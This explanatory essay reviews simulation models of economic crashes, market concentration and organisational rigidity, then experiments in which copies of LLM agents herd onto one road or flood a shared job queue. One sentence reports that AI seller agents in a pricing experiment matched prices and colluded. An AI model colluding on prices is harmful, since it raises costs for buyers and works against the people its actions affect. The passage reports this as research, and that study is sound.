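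An agent fails when its average balance over roughly the last five rounds drops below a floor, σ. If σ is positive, the agent has to make a profit, but if σ is negative, it can run losses, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as permission to borrow.

With a loose floor of −1.6, bankruptcies came in regular waves. A crash lasted 10 to 20 rounds, and at its peak about 10 per cent of agents failed in each round. Almost every agent was gone by the end of one full cycle, including many that had been well above the floor. With a tighter floor of −0.75, there were no waves, and only about 3 per cent of agents failed in any round.

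The third regime appeared when agents had to make a profit. With the profit floor at 0.2, close to 30 per cent of them failed in every round, and few lasted longer than three or four rounds. They failed before they could adapt to the market, so the prices of goods had no relation to supply or demand. Mass failure was permanent in this economy, with no cycle of boom and collapse.

In the stable regime, individual markets still boomed and crashed, although the economy as a whole was steady. Products split into cheap ones with high demand and expensive ones with low demand, and a popular product could suddenly lose its place. If a large buyer failed, sellers produced less and the price crept up. Once the price passed the average for all products, the remaining buyers also cut back, demand collapsed, and another product took over.

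Sharma and colleagues found that the waves have the same cause as those in Mark 0. When some agents failed, the average profits of the survivors nearly always fell. But credit has different effects in the two models. In Mark 0, crises occur at intermediate debt limits and very easy credit produces full employment, whereas in Sharma and colleagues' model, easy credit produces the crises and intermediate limits prevent them.

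The likely reason is that the limits apply to different things. Mark 0 limits a firm's accumulated debt, and easy credit in that model also lets households save enough to absorb the defaults. Sharma and colleagues limit recent losses, and their agents have no savings to cushion them when others fail. These simulations therefore don't show that easy credit causes crises in general. In each, the debt limit determines which regime the economy is in, and failures spread when they weaken the survivors.

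The agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Bouchaud, Tarzia and Zamponi worked on both, and the newer model's behavioural rules follow the style of the older one's. Work on financial markets, which began with a different idea about debt, provides more independent support.

### Minsky's hypothesis

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity make an economy fragile. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by how much of their debt payments their income can cover. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and the loan itself out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest, but has to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest out of income, and has to borrow more or sell assets.

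Suppose a firm earns 10 a year and owes 100 at 6 per cent interest. If it has to repay 4 of the loan each year, it is a hedge borrower. If the whole 100 falls due this year, it is a speculative borrower, because it must borrow again to repay. If interest rates then rise to 12 per cent, it becomes a Ponzi borrower, although its business has not changed.

Minsky's first theorem is that an economy is stable under some patterns of borrowing and unstable under others. His second is that during long periods of prosperity, an economy moves from the stable patterns to the unstable ones. When central banks raise interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers turn into Ponzi borrowers and have to sell assets to meet their payments. If many sell at once, asset prices collapse. Minsky allows that government intervention also shapes actual business cycles, but in his theory they can occur without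 an outside shock.

Minsky calls these theorems, but he doesn't derive them mathematically, and the evidence in his essay is historical. Later modellers have tried to supply the mathematics. *From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)* (2026), for example, adds speculative lending to a model of the whole economy and produces repeated booms and busts. But stock prices in this model can crash at random, with a probability that rises with speculation. Because the model assumes these crashes, it can explain when they become likely but not why prices fall so abruptly.

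### A margin call

In the leverage cycle, the borrowers' own selling drives prices down. Leverage is the value of a fund's assets divided by its own money. Suppose a fund has 20 of its own and borrows 80 to buy assets worth 100. Its leverage is 5, the most the bank allows.

If prices fall by 10 per cent, the assets are worth 90. The fund still owes 80, so its own money halves from 20 to 10, and its leverage rises from 5 to 9.

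The bank now makes a margin call, a demand that the fund bring its leverage back to 5. If the fund can find 8 in new cash, it can pay down the loan to 72 and keep all its assets. If it can't, it may hold assets worth only 50 with 10 of its own money, so it has to sell 40 to repay half the loan. A 10 per cent fall in prices thus forces the fund to sell 44 per cent of what it holds, even if it thinks that prices are now a bargain.

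If those sales push prices down by another 5 per cent, the remaining assets are worth 47.5 and the fund has 7.5 of its own. It is now allowed to hold only 37.5, so it has to sell another 10. Other funds with similar loans have to sell at the same time. A fund that invested 20 without borrowing would have lost 2 in the first fall and could have started buying.

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market in which funds buy an asset when its price is below what they believe it is worth. More aggressive funds borrow more to do so. Other traders buy and sell almost at random, and investors move their money to whichever funds have done well recently.

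Without borrowing, price changes roughly followed a bell curve, because the funds cushioned drops by buying whenever prices fell. When funds could hold assets worth up to ten times their own money, large falls became far more common. The largest falls all happened when at least one fund was at its leverage limit. The random traders did not cause the crashes, since their demand did not change unusually when the crashes happened.

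Competition between funds makes the crashes recur. In quiet times, the funds that borrow most earn the highest returns and attract the most investors, so average leverage rises. Then a crash wipes out the most aggressive funds, average leverage drops, and the build-up starts again. To test whether higher leverage brings higher returns, Thurner and colleagues gave nine funds a leverage limit of 3 and varied the limit of the tenth. The tenth fund earned more than the others whenever its limit was above 3. Failed funds return after 100 steps with their original wealth, so this model too depends on a revival rule.

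This is close to Minsky's second theorem, with a mechanism that a computer can simulate. Money flows to the funds that were already borrowing the most, so the mechanism doesn't require anyone to become greedier or more optimistic.

Caution by lenders can make markets less stable. When Thurner and colleagues had all the banks tighten their limits after prices became volatile, more funds went bankrupt, at least for maximum leverage between 7 and 15, because the banks were forcing every fund to sell while prices were already volatile. Farmer describes a simpler leverage model, with one bank and one fund, that depends on the same kind of caution. After a crash, prices move slowly, measured risk declines, and the bank borrows more, until its position is so large that a small fall in prices forces it to sell. If the bank is small compared with the fund, or has little appetite for risk, the price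 settles down and no cycle begins.

When Farmer and a co-author presented this model at the OECD, a discussant objected that the cycle would disappear if the bank had rational expectations, meaning it understood how the market works and acted on that knowledge. The objection is correct, and a similar one probably applies to Mark 0, whose firms keep hiring at a loss until they go bankrupt. Farmer answered that few investors before 2008 understood what was coming. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of 2008, but it also means the crashes depend on how far ahead the traders can see.

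### Crashes without concentration

All these models can produce recurring collapse without a monopoly, but only under some settings. In Mark 0, the debt limit must be neither tight nor loose, and in the leverage models, there must be enough borrowed money in the market.

Mark 0 is the clearest example of recurring crises without market concentration. Gualdi and colleagues mapped the behavior of its fixed-wage version with 5,000 firms and β set to zero, so households offered every firm an equal share of their spending regardless of its price. No firm could take over the market by undercutting the others. With equal shares, 5,000 firms have an HHI of 2 on a scale that goes up to 10,000, and the economy still had recurring crises. When households did consider price, the range of debt limits that produced crises narrowed.

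Mark 0 has no phase of rigidity either. Firms close the same fraction of the gap between output and demand late in the boom as they did at the start. The economy becomes fragile because debts accumulate.

In Thurner and colleagues' simulated market, one fund comes to dominate only after a collapse. Twice in one long run, a crash wiped out eight of the ten funds and left the two most cautious. One of those two then held most of the funds' wealth for long periods, while the failed funds had yet to return.

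## How simulated markets concentrate and lose their leaders

A market can become concentrated without a crash, even if no seller is better than the others. Suppose four water sellers each sell 100 bottles, which gives an HHI of 2,500. In every round, each seller's sales rise or fall by half, with equal probability. If luck is evenly spread, two sellers sell 150 bottles after the first round and two sell 50. After the second, one seller's sales have risen twice, to 225, two sellers have had one rise and one fall and sell 75 each, and the last seller's sales have fallen twice, to 25. The market still sells 400 bottles, but the HHI is now about 3,900.

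The gaps between sellers keep widening. After 50 rounds, two sellers typically differ by about five wins. Each extra win triples the ratio of their sizes, so one is more than 200 times as large as the other. A leader can still lose its place, but that takes an increasingly long run of bad luck.

### Wealth condensation

Physicists have studied the same process in models of traders' wealth. They call the extreme outcome, in which a few traders hold a large part of all the wealth however many traders there are, wealth condensation. In 2000 Bouchaud, who later helped create Mark 0, and Marc Mézard described each trader's wealth W with the equation

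dWᵢ/dt = ηᵢWᵢ + Σⱼ (JᵢⱼWⱼ − JⱼᵢWᵢ),

where ηᵢ is a random return on trader i's investments and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which j's money flows to i through trade. The random returns drive fortunes apart. Trade pulls them back together, because the rich spend more than the poor.

If everyone trades equally with everyone else, the number of traders richer than some large amount w falls in proportion to w^−μ, with

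μ = 1 + J/σ².

Here J is the overall rate of trade and σ² is half the variance of the random returns. When J equals σ², μ is 2, and the number of traders with more than 2w is a quarter of the number with more than w. Less trade lowers μ and makes wealth more unequal. Condensation requires μ to fall below 1, which can happen when trade is weak and each trader deals with only a few others.

In the yard-sale model, wealth concentrates even though every exchange is fair. Two traders meet and toss a coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's money. If each starts with 100 and the fraction is 20 per cent, the first toss leaves them with 120 and 80, so the next stake is only 16. If the poorer trader wins the second toss, it has 96 and the other has 104. A win and a loss together cost the poorer trader 4 per cent of its money, and over many tosses one trader ends up with nearly everything.

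A small wealth tax, with the proceeds divided equally among the traders, prevents this. Bruce Boghosian and colleagues later showed that if the richer trader also has an edge in each toss, the tax must be large enough to offset that edge. Otherwise one trader still ends up with a fixed fraction of the total wealth.

Among firms, new entrants can have the same effect as the tax. Some of the growth models that *Innovation and imitation* (2020) discusses combine random growth in proportion to size with a steady arrival of new firms at the smallest size. But in all these models the leader falls only through bad luck, which doesn't become more likely the longer it leads. Its customers or money pass to others, so its fall doesn't harm the rest of the economy.

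### Profit, research and imitation

Size itself becomes an advantage when firms invest in research. In the simulations that the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built in the 1970s and 1980s, profit pays for research, research lowers a firm's costs, and lower costs bring it a larger market share and more profit.

Suppose two firms each sell 100 units at a price of 10 and a unit cost of 8, and spend half their profit on research. Every 100 spent gives a 10 per cent chance of a discovery that cuts the firm's unit cost by 1. At first both firms have a 10 per cent chance. Then one makes a discovery and expands to 120 units, which pushes the price down to 9.50. Its profit is now 300 and its rival's is 150, so its chance of making the next discovery is 15 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for the rival.

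Imitation can break the loop, because a rival that spends its research money on copying needs only one success to bring its cost down to the leader's level, however many discoveries the leader needed to get there. *Concentration, stagnation and inequality* (Terranova and Turco, 2022) summarises a 1978 analysis in which Nelson and Winter found that concentration depended heavily on how well firms could imitate each other. Large firms also had less incentive to invest if they expected a high enough mark-up (the margin between price and cost). This limits concentration, because a leader that holds back output leaves customers for its rivals.

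Faster innovation does not necessarily help small firms. *History-Friendly models* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) says that Nelson and Winter's 1982 model was mainly meant to show that high rates of innovation produce a very concentrated industry.

This loop explains a leader's rise better than its fall. In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" to describe how new products and methods displace old ones, along with the firms that depend on them. But this process can happen continuously rather than in waves. *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy* (2023) points out that Schumpeter's account implies that some firms are failing and others are starting up at any given time.

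Waves of destruction are harder to produce entirely from within a model. *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution* (2009) attempts this with a model in which new goods arise endogenously and can drive out existing ones. The model tracks goods, not firms' market shares, so it cannot show whether dominant firms lose their lead.

### The industry life cycle

Many real industries go through a shakeout. *Demand, innovation, and the dynamics of market structure* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual explanations. When a technology is new, many firms try different versions of it, and none satisfies everyone. Eventually most customers settle on one version, the dominant design. Firms that make it can then produce on a large scale and learn from experience, new firms find it harder to enter, and most of the other firms fail.

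Prices usually keep falling as output grows, so a wave of bankruptcies alone is poor evidence of a collapse, whether the sellers are car makers or LLMs.

Some industries never concentrate in this way. Malerba and colleagues give the examples of custom software, where customers want different things, and trucking, where large firms have little advantage.

### A simulated computer industry

A "history-friendly" model starts from a verbal account of how one real industry developed. *History friendly models* (Capone, Malerba and colleagues, 2019) explains that modellers turn this account into equations to test whether it is logically consistent. They can then change parts of the history to see which causes mattered.

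The best-known example is a model of the computer industry by Malerba, Nelson, Luigi Orsenigo and Winter. They wanted to explain why IBM came to dominate mainframes and kept its lead when microprocessors arrived, but did not dominate personal computers (PCs).

In the 2007 version, six firms start with borrowed money and try to design a mainframe. Research makes a computer perform better and makes it cheaper, but progress slows as the design approaches the limits of the technology. Firms fail if they run out of money before they have a product good enough to sell. The others put part of their profits back into research.

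The probability that a buyer chooses computer i is proportional to

Mᵢ^a × (sᵢ + d)^b,

where M is the computer's merit, s is its market share as a fraction, and d is a small constant that gives newcomers a chance. The exponent a measures how closely buyers compare quality, and b measures how strongly they follow the crowd. Suppose two computers are equally good and have 60 and 40 per cent of the market. Ignoring d, the leader wins 69 per cent of the next buyers if b is 2, and 88 per cent if b is 5.

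With both exponents at 2, the HHI averaged about 5,950 at the end of 1,000 runs. Raising b to 5 increased the average to about 9,930, which is almost a complete monopoly, and raising a to 5 instead increased it to 9,870. When buyers compare quality closely, a firm with a slightly better computer wins most of the sales, and the profits pay for its next improvement.

Malerba and colleagues noted in 2001 that a market with less customer loyalty can become more concentrated. The same could happen if AI shopping agents compare products more carefully than people do.

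### When new technology unseats the leader

Each run has 150 steps, and the microprocessor becomes available at step 30. Five steps later, 20 new firms with their own funding start designing computers that use it. Computers built with microprocessors can eventually be better and cheaper than those built with transistors, but the new firms' first designs are worse than what the established firms already sell.

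An established firm has to notice the new technology before it can adopt it. The probability that it does is

[(x + y)/2]¹⁵,

where x is how far the firm has advanced towards the limits of the old technology, and y is how far the best newcomer has advanced towards the limits of the new one. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.5, the probability is about 0.5 per cent. If both are 0.9, it is 21 per cent. Adoption then costs a fixed sum plus 60 per cent of the firm's reserves. Established firms therefore rarely react until the newcomers have done much of the work.

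The outcome depended on who was buying. These are the averages in the mainframe market when buyers strongly followed the crowd:

| Buyers | Final HHI | Runs in which an established firm led | Share held by firms using microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers only | 9,983 | 99.2% | 12% |
| 10% willing to experiment | 9,669 | 96.5% | 60% |
| 20% willing to experiment | 9,245 | 77.1% | 97% |
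| 30% willing to experiment | 8,992 | 64.4% | 100% |
| A separate group that wants cheap computers | 3,982 | 0% | 100% |

The experimenters buy computers with microprocessors just because they are new. Their purchases keep some newcomers in business long enough to improve the technology, and established firms then adopt it. With enough experimenters, the new technology nearly always took over, but an established firm still led in most runs.

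The separate group of buyers changed the result because transistor computers could never meet their needs. Newcomers could sell to these buyers without facing an established rival, improve their machines, and then enter the mainframe market. In all 1,000 runs, the old leader lost first place.

Careful buyers did not help newcomers the way experimental buyers did. When customers compared the available computers closely and had similar tastes, the newcomers failed because their early products were worse. A shopping agent told to find the best computer available today would probably behave like these customers. If most buyers used such agents, an established seller could be harder to displace.

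The 2001 version also covers IBM's move into PCs. In that simulated market, customers cared about quality and price but had little brand loyalty, since rival machines could run the same software. IBM's new division gained a substantial share of the market but did not dominate it. When microprocessors arrived before any firm dominated mainframes, IBM did not gain a substantial share of the PC market. IBM dominated both markets when large research budgets and advertising mattered more, and when it could move more money into PCs at lower cost.

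Malerba and colleagues repeated their 2007 simulations with 100 random sets of parameters, and the results held up. The test covered a narrow range, because each of the 12 parameters they changed stayed within 10 per cent of its usual value.

The leader's fall in this model also depends on events set from outside. Malerba and colleagues chose when microprocessors appear and supplied the new firms and their money. Capone and colleagues review later models in which entry depends on expected profits or on how many firms have left the market. Such entry rules would explain when challengers arrive, but a challenger also needs a technology good enough to beat the leader's.

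The model has no wages or employment, so we can learn little from it about harm to the wider economy. Malerba and colleagues argue that even the industry's old customers may be much better off in the long run, because competition from the newcomers brings them better computers.

### Waves from new industries

*Growth, Concentration and Inequality* (Mellacher, 2021) simulates many industries, with 10,000 workers and 100 entrepreneurs. Households divide their spending equally among the active industries, and firms within each industry compete by choosing how much to produce. An entrepreneur can found an industry if there is an unused technological opportunity, or enter an existing one by copying a firm.

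There are 25 opportunities at the start, half of them already in use. In some versions, advances in basic research raise the number to 100 at step 1,000.

Each firm assigns some workers to invention and others to imitation. The probability that it successfully copies the industry leader is

θ = 1 − exp[−ψL / (1 + ϕ(A − a))],

where L is the number of workers assigned to imitation, ψ is how easy imitation is, and A and a are output per worker at the leader and the imitator. The parameter ϕ is the penalty for being far behind.

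For an entrepreneur trying to enter the industry, L and a are both 1. With Mellacher's value of 0.3 for ψ, the probability of success is 26 per cent when the leader's productivity is also 1. If ϕ is 0.5 and the leader's productivity rises to 9, the probability falls to 6 per cent. With no penalty, it stays at 26 per cent.

Under these rules, concentration in an industry falls and then rises. The founder of a new industry has a monopoly until its profits attract imitators. But the leading firms keep raising their productivity, which makes it harder for laggards to catch up and for entrepreneurs to enter, so the industry drifts back towards a single firm. If new opportunities arrive at step 1,000, entrepreneurs found more industries and the process starts again.

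Without the penalty, the long rise in concentration does not occur. A larger batch of opportunities prolongs the early part of the wave, and a lower chance of successfully founding an industry lengthens the whole wave.

Mellacher measures concentration by averaging the HHI over all industries, so the average can fall when less concentrated industries appear, even if every old monopoly survives. If 25 industries become 100, the 75 new ones make up three quarters of the average. Because spending is divided equally among industries, each old industry's share of demand also falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The leader of an old industry can therefore lose most of its sales and still hold its monopoly.

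The average can also miss concentration of ownership, because one entrepreneur may own leading firms in many industries. In the runs without a penalty, concentration within each industry stayed lower, but successful entrepreneurs could enter one industry after another. As a result, market power across the whole economy sometimes ended up with fewer entrepreneurs.

In this model, new industries temporarily reduce total employment. They take spending from older industries, which then need fewer workers. Because the new industries are more concentrated, they don't hire enough people to make up for all the lost jobs. This would happen even if no dominant firm went bankrupt.

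New technology could not reset the market when Mellacher prevented established firms from imitating. Every industry ended as a monopoly, even in the runs with new opportunities and no penalty for distance, and in the long run only one entrepreneur was left.

Mellacher infers from these runs that growth, inequality and concentration evolve in waves. But the model follows Schumpeter in treating basic research as external to the economy, and new opportunities arrive only once, at step 1,000. The first wave uses up the opportunities available at the start, and the second depends on the new ones, so the cycle does not generate itself. The model could still describe a real economy if discoveries arrive in large, widely spaced batches.

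The imitation rule also helps produce the result by assumption, because it uses the absolute difference in productivity. If the leader's productivity is 2 and the laggard's is 1, the difference is 1. If both become ten times as productive, the difference is 10, and imitation is much harder even though the leader is still only twice as productive. Mellacher can cite evidence that knowledge spreads less between technologically distant firms, but it does not show that imitation should keep getting harder when the ratio stays the same.

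*Growth, Inequality and Declining Business Dynamism* (Mellacher, 2021, revised in 2023) uses a later version of the model, in which firms learn about their competitors from past data, and fits it to American figures on growth and inequality. Antitrust policy was much more effective than changes in technological factors at making the simulated economy more dynamic. This weakens the case that new technology will reliably restore competition by itself.

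### When concentration lasts

Terranova and Turco simulate an economy in which concentration begins without new technology from outside. It has 2,000 workers, 20 firms that make machines, and 200 firms that use those machines to make consumer goods. The machine makers do research to improve their products, while the consumer-goods firms do research only to learn how to use better machines.

A firm that knows too little cannot fully benefit from an advanced machine. Firms with more knowledge therefore choose better machines, produce at lower cost and gain market share. They spend part of their profits on more research, which widens their lead. Firms also learn from each other's research, but too little to close the gap.

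The firms all started out the same, but a wave of concentration appeared early in every run. As the leaders grew, they raised their mark-ups, which moved income from workers to owners. Workers in the model spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners only 60 per cent, so moving 100 from wages to profits reduces spending by 30. Demand weakened, goods went unsold, and firms invested less.

What happened next depended on whether the machine makers could copy each other. Terranova and Turco ran each version 25 times for 1,000 periods and obtained these averages:

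| | Machine makers can imitate | Machine makers cannot imitate |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 128 | 1,738 |
| Output growth per period | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| Unemployment | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| Profits as a share of output | 14.5% | 57% |
| Bankruptcy rate | 2.8% | 4.9% |

Imitation made the machines more alike, so greater knowledge no longer gave firms much advantage, and the firms that were behind caught up. Without imitation, the gap between firms kept growing. The extra bankruptcies were mostly among small, unproductive firms. Even this version did not produce a monopoly, since an HHI of 1,738 is roughly what six firms of equal size would have.

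Weak spillovers were enough to start the wave but not to sustain it. When Terranova and Turco strengthened spillovers in the version with imitation, making ten times as much of each firm's research available to the others, almost nothing changed because small firms still lacked the skills to use it. When they also gave every firm those skills, growth rose to 0.52 per cent per period, but the HHI also rose, from about 129 to 202.

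Terranova and Turco conclude that the persistence of concentration matters more than its level. If market shares keep moving to whichever firms are most productive, concentration can accompany faster growth. Concentration does more damage when the same firms stay dominant and can keep charging high prices.

*Mind the Knowledge Gap!* (Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco, 2023) extended the model and found that concentration lasted only when machine makers found it harder to imitate each other and consumer-goods firms also found it harder to adopt new machines. Moderate patent protection could raise growth, but strong protection slowed it and increased market power. Because this model builds on the earlier one, its results are not independent confirmation.

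The early wave in Terranova and Turco's model is endogenous, because the innovations come from the firms' own research, but it happens only once. The HHI falls and stays low with imitation, and keeps rising without it. Owners also refinance bankrupt firms from their own wealth, so the leaders' rivals can shrink but never disappear for good.

When the leaders lose their advantage to imitators, mark-ups fall, wages recover and growth picks up. If they keep it, the economy stagnates but does not collapse, and output still grows about half as fast as it does with imitation.

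## Rigidity, and whether it leads to collapse

In the four-phase story, stagnation leads to collapse because the leading firms become rigid and cannot cope when conditions change. But "rigid" can refer to prices, market structure or strategies, and each kind of rigidity affects the risk of collapse differently.

Prices are rigid when sellers don't change them after costs or demand change. In the earlier example with two water sellers, each bottle cost 2 and the competitive price was 6. If the cost rises to 8, sellers that adjust will charge 10, sell 4 bottles each and earn 8. Sellers that keep charging 6 will sell 8 bottles each and lose 16 every round. If they continue until they run out of money, the market collapses, though a single price change would have prevented it. Flexible prices can also be dangerous, as in the spiral of forced sales in the leverage models.

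Market structure is rigid when newcomers cannot win customers from established sellers. This can keep prices high and slow growth, but it doesn't by itself make output fall. Output can fall if the dominant seller fails for some other reason and nobody can quickly take its place.

Strategies become rigid when they lose variety. If all sellers behave the same way, a change that ruins one ruins the rest, leaving no survivor with a better method for others to copy. This is the most direct route to collapse because the sellers fail together. However, uniformity does no harm as long as the shared strategy works.

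### The argument as premises

The argument from rigidity to collapse needs four premises:

1. Success makes firms or agents rigid.
2. Conditions change, so that their usual behaviour now causes losses.
3. They continue to behave the same way despite the losses.
4. Their failures coincide or spread, and nobody replaces their output in time.

A market can satisfy the first three premises without collapsing. In the simulated computer industry, some slow-moving leaders lost their place to newcomers with better computers, so customers still had a supplier. Even if all four premises hold, they explain only one collapse, not a cycle.

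### How success can make an organisation rigid

*Rigidity of Social Systems* (Harrington, 1999) models a company or government as a hierarchy in which members compete in pairs for promotion. The winner moves up a level and the loser leaves. Each pair faces either a common situation or a rare one, and each situation has its own best response. Flexible members always choose the best response. Rigid members always do the same thing, which in most cases is the best response to the common situation. If only one member of the pair responds correctly, that member wins. If both do, the one with more practice at that response wins.

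Suppose the common situation occurs 60 per cent of the time. A flexible member that has never met the rare situation beats a rigid rival 70 per cent of the time, by winning half of the contests in the common situation and all of those in the rare one. But once the flexible member has responded to the rare situation even once, the rigid rival has more practice at the common response and wins every contest in the common situation, so the flexible member wins only 40 per cent of the time.

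New members imitate someone at the top, but they see only that person's record and have to guess the rule behind it. In an organisation with 15 levels that starts with only flexible members, 35 per cent of those who reach the top have never met the rare situation, compared with about 0.1 per cent if there were no selection. The records of these members show the same response every time, as a rigid member's would, so newcomers who are inclined to be rigid copy them by always doing the same thing. Rigid members at the top are easier to identify, because nearly all of them have responded wrongly to the rare situation at least once.

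Rigidity can take over a flexible organisation more easily than flexibility can take over a rigid one. In more than half of the settings Harrington tried, a rigid norm could persist even when all newcomers were inclined to be flexible. Hierarchies with fewer levels favoured flexibility. More frequent change usually favoured it too, but in a very stable environment, more change could help rigidity spread by making rigid members easier to recognise.

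This supports the premise that success breeds rigidity, but only for members who follow simple rules. In another paper, Harrington (1999) assumed that all members were equally sophisticated and chose their behaviour strategically, and found that those at the top were more flexible than those at the bottom. The model of rigid norms also has no competing organisations, and Harrington leaves open whether a rigid organisation would survive competition from flexible ones.

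### Agents that keep losing

LLM agents sometimes keep making a poor choice even when they can see the results. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads in each round. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own choices and travel times from the previous five rounds, along with a message sent to all drivers.

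When the message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, trips averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Few switched, and none of the ten simulated populations escaped this pattern within 100 rounds.

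These agents kept losing without changing their behaviour, as the argument requires, but there was no collapse. Nobody could go bankrupt or leave, so the trips stayed slow. In a market, the same behaviour could exhaust the sellers' cash.

The agents could switch roads, but they did so together. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous round's travel times, nearly all of the agents moved to the emptier road at once and made it just as crowded. Travel times fell only in later rounds. Groups of 20 people playing the same game averaged about 62 minutes with either message. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which kept the groups close to an even split.

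### When a firm's decline does not spread

In *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents*, Axtell (1999) models firms that decline because their members stop working hard. Each worker divides their time between work and leisure, and the members of a firm share its output equally. Working together is more productive, because output rises faster than total effort E:

output = aE + bE^β, with β greater than 1.

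Suppose output equals the square of total effort. Each worker has one unit of time, and their well-being is the square root of income times leisure. If all workers choose the effort that is best for themselves, firms of different sizes compare as follows:

| Members | Effort per member | Income per member | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
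| 25 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

In a firm of four, each member puts in half the effort of someone working alone and earns as much. As the firm grows, each member keeps a smaller share of what their extra effort produces, so they work less. In a firm of 25, each member would be better off working alone.

In Axtell's model, workers differ in how much they value income, and they can join another firm or start their own. A successful firm attracts new members until many of them are free riders. The most productive members eventually leave, and the firm shrinks.

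Axtell (2016), in *120 Million Agents Self-Organize into 6 Million Firms*, ran this model at the scale of the American private sector. Each month, 4 per cent of workers compared their own firm with those of a few acquaintances and with starting a new one. About 3 million people changed jobs and about 100,000 firms opened each month. Every firm eventually died, after about 14 or 15 years on average, but the number of firms stayed close to 6 million. The largest firm usually had around a million workers, but it was not always the same firm.

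In Axtell's model, large firms declined all the time without bringing down the economy. A declining firm releases workers who can make other firms more productive, whereas a bankruptcy in Mark 0 took money from households and hurt the surviving firms. But firms in Axtell's model can sell everything they make at a fixed price, so the model cannot show what happens when they compete for customers. Axtell also chose about a dozen parameters to fit American data, so the realistic number of firms is not an independent prediction.

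Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may not shirk. If so, a firm staffed by AI agents would escape the decline that Axtell describes. In his model, free riding stops a firm from growing indefinitely, so without it one firm could end up employing everyone.

### When copies of one model fail together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents running on the same model made the same choice. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Another group played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if all do. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once.

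In the experiment closest to an economic collapse, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The agents' own strategy created the conditions that made it fail, without any outside shock.

However, the experiment doesn't show that uniformity caused the failure. Agents with very different habits might also flood a queue if each expected the others to, and Anthropic reports no comparison with people or a mixture of models. Acting alike doesn't always destroy a market, either. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, sellers matched each other's prices and colluded.

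Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. Ezaki and colleagues' experiment suggests that not every difference in background helps. Their agents had different travel histories and were told to value time slightly differently, but most still crowded onto one road. Sending them different messages worked better. In groups of 20, trips averaged 95 minutes when every agent received the warning, 71 when every agent received only the previous travel times, and 65 when 5 received the warning and 15 the travel times.

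The choice of model also mattered. After the same warning, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also tended to avoid the recommended road, but they never became stuck on the other one. The warning added only about 3 to 5 minutes to their trips. GPT-5.4 mini did not become stuck when it was allowed to reason before choosing, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, became stuck even without the warning. A mixture of models might therefore avoid becoming stuck and still favor the same road, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test one.

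*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) mixed two Google models. Eleven agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side won. When only one agent ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, it earned 0.11 points more per round than the other ten, which ran the weaker Flash-Lite. This advantage disappeared when two or three agents ran Pro. When six did, the Pro agents earned 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents because they tended to choose the same side and became the majority.

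Mixing the models still made the group less erratic. The variance of the vote was 2.6 times what coin tosses would produce with 11 copies of Pro, and 1.6 times with six copies of Pro and five of Flash-Lite. Giving each agent a private random number generally made the copies of Pro act less alike, but did not restore their advantage. Chong and colleagues ran each combination only one to three times, so these figures are rough.

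Mixing may also become less effective as models improve. Chong and colleagues cite a study by Ross and colleagues, which found that different LLMs' choices become more correlated as the models become more capable.

People can limit the damage by choosing options the agents avoid. In Ezaki and colleagues' groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the emptier road. Trips in these groups averaged 71 minutes (44 for people and 80 for agents), compared with about 96 in groups of 20 agents. In a market, a similar advantage would attract sellers with different strategies, if they could enter. Uniform strategies are therefore more dangerous when the market's structure is also rigid.

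### A cycle driven by imitation

The network model in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) repeatedly collapses and recovers. It has 100 agents, each either a cooperator or a defector. A cooperator gives up some payoff for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour gains three times that amount. Defectors give up nothing but still gain from cooperating neighbours.

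If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, each step of the main example works like this:

1. The program calculates every agent's total payoff from its neighbours.
2. It chooses a role model at random, giving each agent a weight of 1.01 raised to the power of its payoff.
3. A newcomer copies the role model's strategy, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting the opposite one instead.
4. The newcomer links to the role model with probability p = 0.6, and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q = 0.85.
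5. The program removes a randomly chosen existing agent and all its links.

Among cooperators, agents with more links earn more, and more newcomers imitate them. The newcomers also copy the links of the agents they imitate, so the network becomes dense and prosperous.

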